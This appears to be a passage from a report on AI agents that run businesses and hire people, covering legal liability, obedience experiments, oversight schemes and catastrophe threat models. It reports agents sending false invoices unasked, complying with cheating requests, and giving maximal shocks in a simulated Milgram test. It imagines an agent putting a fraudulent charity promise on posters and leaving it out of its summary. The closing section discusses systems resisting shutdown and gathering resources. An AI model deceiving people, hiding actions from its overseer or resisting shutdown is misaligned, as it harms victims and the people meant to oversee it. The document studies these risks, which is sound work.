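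The businesses can more fairly be called autonomous in their everyday decisions. Andon Labs' helper lives near the café but rarely comes in, because Mona is meant to manage without her. Project Vend relied much more on the company's own staff.

### Why both businesses lost money

Most of the mistakes that made the news were cheap. At ordinary shop prices, 120 eggs and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes cost perhaps $100 together, less than 0.5% of the café's starting money. Running out of bread is worse, because a customer who came for a sandwich may not come back.

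But even perfect ordering would not have made the café profitable, because it had too few customers. Suppose each customer spends 100 kronor and the ingredients cost 30, which leaves 70. A barista who costs 200 kronor an hour costs 1,600 kronor for an eight-hour day. The café would need 23 customers a day to cover that, before paying for rent or computing, and ten customers would leave it only 700 kronor.

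Some of that shortage comes from the location, which Mona isn't responsible for because Andon Labs signed the lease. Business Today (2026) describes a visitor who walked past the café twice because the sign was so easy to miss, then emailed Mona about it. Mona could have got a better sign, as could Luna, whose shop lacked a sign permit after five months. Bringing in customers is also part of a manager's job, and the agents in Andon Labs' December trial were weakest at it too.

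Novelty probably hid the problem at first. Andon Market's website advertises coverage by *The New York Times*, *USA Today* and NBC News, publicity that no ordinary candle shop could afford. Luna conceded in a post that curious visitors would not sustain a three-year lease. In Stockholm, the café took in $5,700 in at most four weeks, or over $200 a day. Ten purchases a day would have to average more than $20 each to match that, which is a lot for coffee and a bun, so trade has almost certainly fallen since the spring. Fading curiosity is one likely cause, but the Swedish winter and gaps in the menu could also have kept people away.

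The small budget matters more for the café than for the shop. Mona had little left after the set-up costs and could not have paid for a long advertising campaign. Luna was losing money in September despite still having $62,000, which suggests that the shop's losses came from its stock, prices and computing bill.

How much the computing bill matters depends partly on how busy the business is. An agent that checks emails and cameras around the clock costs about the same whether ten customers come in or two hundred. That might be a minor expense in a busy café, but it can use up the day's takings in a quiet one.

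The agents were responsible for the remaining failures. They forgot rules and orders, made schedules with nobody on them, and made decisions that ignored how a kitchen or a shop works. This happened with Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5, so the failures are not specific to one developer's models. But Andon Labs built the memory and tools in both businesses, and a different set-up might have kept the handbook where Luna could find it. All three models are also older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

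The two trials show that an AI agent can recruit people who stay for months, obtain permits, and keep a business open with only occasional human intervention. They can't establish that an AI manager is worse than a human one, because no human manager ran a similar shop on the same street with the same $100,000. Many human owners lose money in their first six months, though few would have chosen to rely on selling a mix of candles and books about AI.

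The change of model in Stockholm is the closest thing to a comparison, since the café and its barista stayed the same. But the season also changed, the novelty had worn off a little and most of the money was gone. Andon Labs could learn more by having Mona and a human manager place the orders in alternate weeks, then counting what the café threw away and what it ran out of. A few months would be enough to compare their bread orders fairly, but would reveal almost nothing about dismissals, which are too rare in a staff of two or three. To study dismissals, the company could give the same attendance records to a range of agents and experienced managers, without hinting at the handbook, and see who acts and when.

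## Who is legally responsible when software hires and buys

No legal system treats an AI agent as a person, so a court can't fine one or send it to prison. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that US law lets an agent's wallet move money, but nobody can hold the agent responsible when something goes wrong. For every purchase, job and offence, a court has to find a person or company behind the agent. This is usually easy for a purchase and harder for a job, and for a crime there may be nobody to find.

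### A purchase the operator did not want

Suppose the treasurer of the residents' association asks for 12 tables and the agent orders 20. In the US, the main law on such orders is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Forty-nine of the 50 states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Under the Act, an "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, can form a contract even if nobody has read the terms. The official comments describe the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, so the association has a contract for 20 tables.

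A private instruction doesn't usually change this. The treasurer may have told the agent to spend no more than $120, but the hire firm had no way of knowing that. She has a better case if the firm had reason to know that something was wrong, because the Act leaves most machine errors to the ordinary law of mistake, which can then release the buyer. An order for 1,200 tables for a small hall might qualify, but an order for 20 would not.

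The Act also lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent cancel the transaction if the agent gave no chance to correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. Lawyers disagree about how far this right extends. Both the Future of Privacy Forum and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggest that it could help people whose shopping agents make mistakes, but the official comment limits it to human error. On that reading, it would help a shopper who typed 100 instead of 10 into a shop's chatbot, but probably not the treasurer, who typed the right number into her own agent.

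Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) also binds a party that uses an electronic agent, whether or not that party reviewed the terms. The other party can escape the contract if no person had a chance to review the terms beforehand.

Even when the contract is binding, the buyer may be able to recover the money through a bank or card issuer, depending on how the agent paid. The table is based on *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin.

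| Payment | US rule when an agent exceeds its instructions | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card or bank account | The payment counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent the card details and permission to pay | The consumer |
| Consumer's credit card | The payment probably counts as authorised, but the consumer can dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed | Often the merchant |
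| Company's bank transfer | The payment stands if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith | The company |

Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks largely settled. Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), warned that banks could end up paying for agents' mistakes. The debit card rule, Regulation E, leaves some room for this view. Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), a consumer is "fully liable" when a person she trusted with her card exceeds the authority she gave, unless she has told the bank to stop that person's payments. But the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither.

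A bank could reply that the consumer gave her card to the company that provides the agent. If she built the agent herself, the bank could argue that she made the payment with her own tool. Either argument would leave her with the loss, so Goodwin's reading seems more likely to prevail. The payments vendor Chargeflow (2026) found no guidance from regulators on the question as of November.

Fraud can change the result, because Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card details by fraud. If a consumer's agent told a stranger her card number, much as Cass gave away its passwords, she would have a good claim against her bank. Her claim would be weaker if a dishonest shop had persuaded the agent to pay, because the agent would have made that payment with her permission.

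The least settled disputes are between the user and the company that provides the agent. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The ticket meets every condition the traveller set, but she will probably miss the second flight. No US statute determines whether she or the provider should pay for the missed flight. A court would have to consider what she asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

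A signed spending mandate would help to prove what its signer had authorised, but Wagman (2026) points out in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that authorising an agent to spend money does not authorise it to make judgments.

### A worker who takes a job from an agent

An Iranian lawyer signed up to RentAHuman to see the site as a worker would. The resulting commentary, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (JURIST, 2026), argues that the law hasn't settled whether the worker's client is the agent's developer, the company that owns the account or the platform.

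In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act expressly allows a contract between an electronic agent and a human being, and it attributes the agent's acts to whoever uses it. So when the residents' association's agent hires someone to put up posters for the book sale, the association is the worker's client. The worker may struggle to find out who the client is, because an agent can register on RentAHuman with only a name and an email address. Escrow may secure the worker's fee, but a worker injured on the job would still need to identify the client in order to sue.

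A worker's rights also depend on whether the law classes them as an employee or an independent contractor. The details vary by country, but the difference is roughly this:

| | Employee | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the minimum wage for the hours worked | The agreed fee, however long the job takes |
| Injury | In most US states, the employer's insurance pays regardless of fault | The worker relies on their own insurance or has to prove that the client was at fault |
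| Dismissal | Many countries require notice and a fair reason, while most US employers need no reason but may not discriminate | The contract decides |

If the $60 poster job took five hours in San Francisco, where the minimum wage is about $19 an hour, the pay would be roughly $35 too low for an employee. The worker could claim that difference only if they were an employee rather than a contractor.

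Courts have struggled with this question for a decade in cases about Uber. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", an intermediate category with a right to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. JURIST notes that an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. RentAHuman's workers set their own hourly rates, which makes the platform look less like an employer than Uber does.

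According to the commentary, the case for employment gets stronger as an algorithm specifies a task more exactly. This is only partly convincing, because clients often give contractors exact specifications. A carpenter who builds a shelf to the millimetre is still a contractor if she decides when and how to build it. Control over how and when someone works usually matters more. An agent that asks for 20 posters by Friday looks like a client. If it sets shifts, watches the shop through cameras and issues warnings, it looks like a manager, and its operator looks like an employer. Luna's staff avoid this uncertainty because Andon Labs formally employs them.

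An employer can't escape its duties by blaming its software. If the security guard whom Claudius tried to hire for $10 an hour had started work, the business would have owed him California's minimum wage. Employers are also responsible for discrimination by their software. According to JURIST, Amazon built an experimental recruiting tool that learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon scrapped the tool before using it on candidates, but would have been liable for any unlawful rejections.

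According to the commentary, the law still needs to establish who the worker's counterparty is, what that party owes the worker, and who is responsible for an instruction that should not have been sent. Its guiding principle is to look at who actually has control, regardless of the paperwork. The principle comes from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, whose 1986 book imagined a company that replaced its staff with machines and bought back all its own shares. Under this principle, an operator who sets an agent's goal and can switch it off would be the client even if the account was in the agent's name.

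### A worker who unknowingly helps with a crime

Suppose a man tells a courier that a stranger's bicycle is his own and pays her to collect it. He is guilty of theft even though he never touched the bicycle, while the courier is not guilty because she honestly believed him. Lawyers call her an innocent agent, using "agent" to mean a person through whom somebody else acts.

Most serious crimes require both an act and a guilty state of mind. English courts have held since 1950 that a helper is guilty only if they know at least the essential facts that make the act a crime. But if the man couldn't describe the bicycle and the courier decided not to ask why, a court might treat her wilful ignorance as knowledge.

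Innocent agency works well when a person planned the crime. If an operator tells an AI agent to arrange a theft and the agent hires an unsuspecting courier, the operator is guilty. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) focuses on crimes that no person intended. He describes a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and discovers weeks later that it has hired people to run an illegal pyramid scheme. The user and developer did not intend the scheme, the workers may not have understood it, and a court can't convict the agent.

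Krook considers five scenarios, mostly under English law, and asks in each whether four parties would be criminally liable:

| Scenario | Operator | AI agent | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime nobody asked for | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The operator asks for a crime | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the operator | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
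| Several operators share an agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Many agents instruct one another | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

He finds that somebody is clearly liable in one of the 20 outcomes, that liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and that the party is not liable in the other nine. He concludes that criminal law has a "responsibility gap".

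The count exaggerates the gap, because five of the nine "not liable" outcomes are for the AI agent itself, which doesn't need to be punished as long as the person using it can be. Using a false name doesn't make an operator less guilty, so the third scenario is mainly a problem of identifying the operator. The serious cases are those in which one or more agents commit a crime that no person wanted.

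Existing law covers part of this remainder. An operator who learns about the pyramid scheme and keeps it running has a guilty state of mind. One who never learns of it may still have to compensate the victims for negligence, which means causing foreseeable harm by failing to take reasonable care. Krook doubts that negligence claims will often succeed, because agents make hundreds of decisions that their users can't predict. But courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the defendant could have predicted each step. Now that Qwen 3.8 has billed strangers for imaginary work, an operator who gives an agent the same instruction without supervising it can hardly claim that false invoices were unforeseeable. Krook accepts that negligence will cover more cases as these risks become common knowledge.

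Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a victim who paid the invoices might do better to demand the money back from whoever received it. Negligence also normally leads to compensation rather than punishment. Criminal negligence requires an extreme disregard for other people's lives and safety, which a careless instruction about invoices wouldn't show.

Competition law may apply to some crimes that nobody intended. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that looks for the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. European authorities can fine a company for an employee's price-fixing even if its managers didn't know about it. They could try to treat an agent's agreement the same way, but a court might object that software is not an employee.

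A platform's duties help mainly with listings that are obviously criminal. In the EU, for example, a website can lose its legal protection if it learns of illegal content and leaves it up. A request to collect a parcel doesn't look illegal, so the platform may have no more reason for suspicion than the worker. A gap therefore remains, though it is narrower than Krook's total suggests. If an agent commits an unforeseen crime through workers who don't know about it, there may be nobody to punish, and the victims may have only a civil claim against an operator who can't pay.

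### Proposed remedies

Some legal scholars would make the agent itself liable. Krook rejects this because he sees no workable way to punish an agent. If a court banned one copy, its user could start another, while a ban on the whole model would affect everyone who used it lawfully. He discusses a proposal to group a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that could sign contracts and pay fines. Victims could then sue the corporation, but they would recover little if it had only $50 in its account.

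Operator liability is more practical. Krook compares agents to dangerous animals. Under English law, the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. A similar rule for agents would spare victims from having to prove negligence. The strongest objection is that it would also hold operators liable when they had taken every reasonable precaution, and some of them couldn't afford to pay. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, could cover the payments. The unfairness to careful operators is a good reason to limit the rule to compensation, so that nobody is imprisoned for an act they couldn't have foreseen.

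Krook would extend strict liability to workers for risks that are common knowledge. This is harder to defend, because a courier who earns $10 for carrying a parcel can't investigate the client, and the operator is much better placed to know what the agent is doing.

Wagman suggests placing the loss from an unwanted purchase on whichever party could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made businesses without chip technology bear certain fraud losses, which encouraged them to upgrade. A New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). But this could reward vague instructions, because a shopper who regretted a purchase could say the agent had misunderstood. Providers would probably respond by asking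 users to approve every purchase, which would remove much of the reason to use an agent.

Rules requiring agents to disclose that they are AI would have helped the applicants Luna interviewed. The EU's AI Act has such a rule for systems that interact directly with people. The main weakness of such rules is that they don't tell a worker whom to sue. Labels are also easy to get wrong, as RentAHuman's listings showed. Requiring disclosure of the operator's verified name would be more useful to an injured or unpaid worker.

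Platforms are the obvious place to collect that name, and they could also screen listings and keep records for the police. They already have some control over who uses their sites. The JURIST commentary describes how its writer registered with RentAHuman from Iran and was told that paid tasks weren't available in his country. His experience also illustrates the strongest objection to platform duties, which is that a company that risks a penalty for admitting the wrong person, but none for excluding the right one, will tend to block whole groups instead of checking people individually.

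## How splitting planning from execution affects oversight

After harm has happened, courts look at what a worker knew. That knowledge also matters earlier, while someone could still stop the plan. When an agent plans the work and people carry it out, more people have a chance to notice that something is wrong, but each may see too little to recognise it.

Staff working for the agent Luna put price tags on the goods against its instructions, and baristas working for the agent Mona told it that eggs would explode in the oven. The agents had made honest mistakes, but workers can also refuse a dishonest job. A printer can turn down an order, and a bank can block a payment or report it. Even people who go along with a plan leave receipts and messages that an investigator can use.

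Compartmentalisation, which means dividing a plan so that each participant sees only one part, has the opposite effect. Suppose the book sale's agent puts a false promise on the posters that the takings will go to a children's hospital, because it expects people to buy more. The printer, the poster worker and the two sellers all see the promise, but they don't know where the money goes. The treasurer knows where it goes, but the agent's weekly summary lists only "posters, $50". Unless she reads a poster, nobody knows enough to recognise the fraud.

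This can happen even when the agent isn't hiding anything. Any division of labour has some of this effect, since a courier doesn't need to see the accounts to deliver a parcel.

### Whether people obey an AI

Four online experiments from 2023, with 1,701 participants in total, tested whether people follow an unethical order from an AI supervisor as readily as one from a human. In the first, 491 people played a personnel officer who had to propose a pay cut for a single parent earning $38,500. After they named a figure, their supervisor told them to cut $4,151, because single parents would probably miss more work. For some the supervisor was an AI called CompNet, and for others a human called Alex Davie. The participants then gave a final figure, and the researchers measured how far they had moved:

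adherence = (final figure − first figure) / (ordered figure − first figure)

A score of 0 means the participant ignored the order, and 1 means they obeyed it fully. The average was 0.24 under the AI and 0.31 under the human. A participant who first proposed a $500 cut and then moved by the average amount would end at about $1,376 under the AI and $1,632 under the human.

The fourth experiment used real money. Its 320 participants believed they were setting a partner's bonus, and their supervisor, either an AI or a human, told them to give a single parent only 8 cents. Adherence was 0.29 under the AI and 0.40 under the human. Both gaps are small, between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, so many people obeyed the AI more than the typical person obeyed the human.

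The researchers suspected that people resist an AI because they think it has less of a mind, but the evidence is mixed. People obeyed a human supervisor no more than the AI when the researchers described the human as having little empathy or foresight, which supports the idea. But they obeyed an AI with a natural voice and supposed emotions no more than a mechanical one.

Other experiments have found smaller gaps or none. In *AI versus humans as authority figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) gave 977 Americans 20 coins each, worth 10 cents apiece. The coins disappeared at one per second until the participant pressed a button. The rule was to wait for a signal before pressing it. The signal came after 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt nobody. About 64 per cent obeyed it, whether they thought ChatGPT or another person had chosen it.

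Two experiments used robots. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) found that when the work was dull, people obeyed a humanoid robot less often than a human supervisor and worked more slowly for the robot. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* describes a milder version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks.

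| Experiment | Order | Under an AI or robot | Under a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay cut, 491 people | Penalise a single parent | Moved 24% of the way | Moved 31% of the way |
| Bonus, 320 people | Penalise a single parent | Moved 29% of the way | Moved 40% of the way |
| Suri and colleagues, 977 people | Obey a pointless rule at a cost | 64.3% obeyed | 63.9% obeyed |
| Maj and colleagues | Keep doing a tedious task | 63% obeyed | 75% obeyed |
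| Science in Poland, 40 people | Give electric shocks | 90% obeyed fully | 90% obeyed fully |

The shock experiment had only 20 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference like the one in the pay-cut experiments. Together, the results suggest people are somewhat warier of an AI when its order would hurt somebody else, but an agent would still find plenty of people willing to do what it asked.

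People may also be as open to dishonest advice from an AI as from a person. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, re-analysed data from an earlier experiment in which such advice increased dishonesty by about 15 per cent. Telling participants whether an AI or a human had written the advice made no difference. In *When Humans Obey AI*, a GPT-4o chatbot told participants to cheat at reporting die rolls, and those who scored higher on a questionnaire about deferring to AI cheated more. An agent that approaches many strangers will meet some who are inclined to defer to AI.

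Any extra wariness also depends on the worker knowing that the client is an AI, and marketplace labels are too unreliable to guarantee that.

### Dishonesty by delegation

Delegation can also change the operator's behaviour. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people rolled a die ten times in private and were paid one cent per point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers. Some participants reported for themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways. The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same results.

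| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people get the machine to cheat without writing down a false number themselves. An operator who tells an agent to make as much money as possible, and then reads only its summary, is similarly removed from the details. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers false invoices without being asked to.

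The dial is an extreme case, though. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, with no clear sign that they asked machines for more of it than humans. In a second task, Köbis and colleagues had people declare earnings for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants intended a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human to declare 85.0 per cent.

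The larger difference was in who carried out a dishonest instruction. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the shares that complied with a request to cheat as much as possible:

| Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Most of the people refused, even though they could earn a bonus for complying. In this experiment, replacing a human worker with software therefore removed someone who would probably have refused.

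CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* describes a similar result from a simulated Milgram experiment with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. The models gave the highest shock in 79 per cent of 80 runs, while 65 per cent of the people in Milgram's original experiment did so. But if a model refused, saying it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, which makes the comparison less fair.

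The models in the die-roll study, which also included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are much older than those of December 2026, so their exact compliance rates are a poor guide to current agents. The findings about instructions may stay useful for longer. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls reduced cheating more than a general reminder about fairness, and it worked best when the researchers added it to the user's own instructions. An operator can write such bans for the dishonesty she expects, but the treasurer probably wouldn't think to forbid an imaginary donation to a hospital.

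### Refusing and reporting

A refusal does little to stop a plan if the agent can simply ask somebody else. Suppose that a share c of the people it asks agree to do the job, a share r report it, and the rest decline and do nothing more. The quiet refusals only cost the agent time. If it keeps asking, the chance that somebody accepts before anybody reports it is c / (c + r). For a plan with n such jobs, the chance of filling all of them is

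P = (c / (c + r))ⁿ

The table takes c = 42 per cent from the die-roll experiment as a starting point. The reporting rates are invented.

| Job | Agree | Report | Chance of filling five jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly dishonest | 42% | 5% | 57% |
| The same, but people are warier of the client | 30% | 5% | 46% |
| The same as the first, but more people report it | 42% | 20% | 14% |
| Looks harmless | 95% | 0.5% | 97% |

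On these assumptions, raising the reporting rate helps far more than making people somewhat less willing to take part. The formula overstates how well the human check works, because it assumes that one report is enough to stop everything. A marketplace or police force may well ignore a complaint about a single odd errand.

The last row shows how compartmentalisation can defeat the check altogether. People who would object to a dishonest job won't do so if none of them can tell that it is dishonest.

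### Recruits in European sabotage cases

Human planners have already hired strangers online for harmful work. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European authorities have arrested many people accused of arson, vandalism or spying for distant Russian handlers. An update from the counter-terrorism research institute ICCT, *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95 per cent of the perpetrators had no formal link to Russian intelligence, and money was the most important motive.

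Recruits differed in how much they knew. According to ICCT, many of the young ones did not know who the real client was. Of the 26 recruits among the 172 who held clear pro-Kremlin views, 25 knew they were working for Russian intelligence. Counter Extremism Project's *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025) reports the view of the project's head, Hans Jakob Schindler, that people hired for a single purpose understand little of the organisation behind it. The British radio station Fosse 107, covering a report by the think tank RUSI, calls some recruitment targets "potentially unwitting".

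People who don't know who the client is can still understand the job. Someone paid to burn down a warehouse knows it is a crime, although someone paid to photograph a railway or put up a poster may think the job is harmless. In the most serious cases, the human check seems to have failed mainly because recruits accepted the money despite seeing the harm.

These recruits also differed from the participants in an online experiment. Many were in debt or out of work, and 44 (26 per cent) had a criminal record. A client who can choose whom to approach will be refused less often than one who approaches people at random, so the 42 per cent in the table may be too low for real recruitment.

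ICCT does not calculate how often plots failed, but its cases include every kind of outcome:

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Attack on a military supplier in Lithuania, September 2024 | Two men failed to set fire to the equipment |
| Parcels that would have burned a courier's building in Bucharest, October 2025 | Romanian and Polish authorities stopped the plot and arrested three people |
| Railway in eastern Poland, November 2025 | The explosion damaged the track, a train narrowly escaped, and the attackers left for Belarus |
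| Warehouse in London holding equipment for Ukraine | It burned down, and a court later sentenced the group's leader, Dylan Earl, to 17 years in prison |

Investigators often took a long time to connect an incident to Russia. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in this update, 29 had happened before the second half of 2025. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 but rarely identified a culprit. Some of those attempts may have had nothing to do with Russia, so we can't conclude that hundreds of hired saboteurs escaped.

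When police made arrests, they often caught only the people who had done the physical work. Serbian police arrested 11 people whose group had left pigs' heads outside mosques around Paris, among other provocations, but the man who had reportedly trained them remained at large. *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'*, an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP, quotes a German security source who described such recruits as "cheap, fast and safe", meaning safe for the handler.

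Compartmentalisation did not fully protect the handlers. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 low-level agents and found strict hierarchies, with handlers and intermediaries between the recruits and the intelligence officers. But the officers' carelessness sometimes exposed a direct link to the recruits. More than a third of the recruits took part in several operations, which gave them more chances to learn about the network and gave investigators more chances to find them. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that three men went on trial in Germany in May 2025, in a case that observers saw as typical of Russia's use of casual recruits.

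All these figures describe plots that became public. Riehle (2026) argues that the focus on "disposable" recruits overlooks those who remain unidentified and are moving on to more complex work. If the known recruits were the careless ones, the known cases overstate how well the human check works.

Banks were a weaker check on handlers than on an ordinary business. CNA's *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025) notes that handlers could avoid the traditional financial system by paying in cryptocurrency. Kinga Redlowska, quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), says that money crosses borders much faster than legal cooperation does.

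The comparison with AI agents is imperfect in several ways. European police can't reach a handler in Russia, but an agent's operator may live within their jurisdiction. The AI company, the card issuer and the marketplace may also hold records of what the agent did. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to a machine could leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

A hostile state also loses less when an attack fails. Redlowska points out that even a failed attack can serve Russia by spreading fear and using up police time. An agent that wants a shop fitted out or a product built needs the work to succeed, so it has to tell its workers much more, which limits how much of a plan it can hide from them.

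On the other hand, a human handler can hold only a few conversations at once, while an agent could write to hundreds of people. The sabotage cases are good evidence that strangers will do serious harm for modest pay, but not of how often an AI agent would ask them to.

### How much the operator should approve

The operator is the only person who is supposed to see the whole plan. She can approve every payment in advance, approve only those above a threshold, or review the results after the agent has spent the money.

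Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, review the evidence on AI agents up to the end of August 2026 and treat human involvement as a control that can itself fail. Requests for approval may come too often or be too technical to follow, and some arrive after the agent has made the important decision. People get used to approving, or accept a recommendation because the agent sounds confident.

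Approval also takes time, as the book sale shows. The agent made eleven payments totaling $1,900, counting the two sellers' wages as one payment. Suppose the treasurer takes half a day to answer each request and the agent waits every time.

| Scheme | Payments approved in advance | Share of the money | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment | 11 | 100% | 5.5 days |
| Approve payments above $150 | 4 | 65% | 2 days |
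| Review afterwards | 0 | 0% | None |

Eleven requests in six weeks are easy to read carefully. But a shop owner whose agent makes forty purchases a day would spend 80 minutes a day on approvals, at two minutes each, and would probably soon stop reading them properly.

For such a shop, approving fewer payments may catch more bad ones. Suppose 60 per cent of the bad purchases are above the threshold. If the owner notices 90 per cent of the bad requests when she sees four a day, she stops 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 per cent of all bad purchases. If she notices only 40 per cent when she sees all forty, she stops fewer, despite doing ten times as much reading. In general, the threshold is better when

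s × a > b

where s is the share of bad purchases above it, a is the share she notices when she gets few requests, and b is the share she notices when she gets them all. Zhu and Cai describe inattention without measuring it, so an owner could estimate a and b by occasionally slipping in a request that she ought to refuse, with a colleague's help.

One weakness of an approval threshold is that the agent can make many small payments that add up to something the owner would have refused, even if it isn't trying to deceive her. Zhu and Cai make the same point about computer actions that are each permitted but together produce a forbidden result. More attention from the owner won't fix this, but ordinary software can help by adding up the payments to each supplier and asking for approval when the total passes a limit.

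Price is also a poor guide to harm. The false posters cost $50, so they would pass under a $150 threshold, and a false promise in an email costs nothing. The treasurer would do better to decide what needs her approval by the kind of action as well as the price. She might let the agent buy $200 of books without asking, but insist on seeing anything it publishes in the association's name or any job that would send a worker into somebody's home.

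The agent should also ask for her approval before it makes its first public promise, and show her the poster itself, not just the price. If it asks her to approve the printing bill after it has told the local newspaper about the hospital, her refusal comes too late.

Reviewing purchases afterwards avoids delay and works well when the agent can return what it bought. Combined with a spending cap, it also limits losses. An agent with a cap of $50 a day and a weekly review can waste at most $350 between reviews. But reviewing a poster afterwards is too late if a thousand people have already read it, and dismissing a worker is serious enough to justify a check in advance. Andon Labs made such a check before it carried out Luna's recommendation.

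When the treasurer checks the bank statement each week, she should also read the suppliers' invoices and the messages to workers, and use the agent's summary only as a guide to them. Zhu and Cai warn that a second AI that reads only the agent's summary is not an independent check.

They recommend leaving routine checks to code and saving human judgement for decisions it could change. In the book sale, software can check the table order against its limit while the treasurer reads the poster.

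Workers can help her if they can reach her without going through the agent. Each listing could give her name and phone number and invite questions about the job. If the worker hired for the posters wondered which hospital would get the money, they could then ask her, the only person who knows that no hospital is involved. She would also get some calls about routine matters such as parking.

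## Whether hired help could serve a catastrophic goal

The treasurer can stop the false posters because she doesn't want to defraud anyone. Some writers on AI risk worry about cases where nobody like her is in charge, either because the operator wants to cause harm or because the AI system acts against its operator's wishes. Such a system could pay people to do its physical work, and these writers fear the result could be a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or worse.

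For hired help to lead to a catastrophe, six things have to be true:

1. A person or an AI system has a destructive aim.
2. It obtains money, and nobody cuts it off.
3. It keeps a long plan on course.
4. It can buy every physical step that it cannot do itself.
5. The people it pays don't see the whole plan, or don't stop it.
6. Nobody else intervenes in time.

How much protection this list gives depends on whether the barriers fail together. Take the last five conditions and suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 30 per cent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

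0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

Now suppose there is one chance in four that the system is so capable that each condition holds 90 per cent of the time, and three chances in four that each holds only 10 per cent of the time. The average for each condition is still 30 per cent, but the chance that all five hold is

0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 14.8%

That is about 60 times as high. Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is over whether very high intelligence alone would overcome every barrier at once.

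### Destructive people and misaligned systems

The European sabotage cases show that destructive people exist. A person who misuses an agent can also supply a bank account, a legal name and some savings, so the agent doesn't have to earn anything. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that the main danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not a system ever "goes rogue". He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find the rogue scenario implausible.

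The person does need the model's cooperation, and developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such refusals will always be easy to get around, because whether a task is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Compartmentalisation can therefore work on a model as it can on the worker who puts up the false posters, since neither knows what the task is for.

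A misaligned system acts against the intent of its developer or user, neither of whom means any harm, so its destructive aim would have to come from somewhere else. *The Problem*, by MIRI, a research institute that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, argues that a system could be destructive without hating anyone. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. Being switched off would also prevent it from reaching the goal, while money and influence help with almost any goal. A sufficiently capable system would therefore tend to resist interference and gather resources, whatever its ultimate goal.

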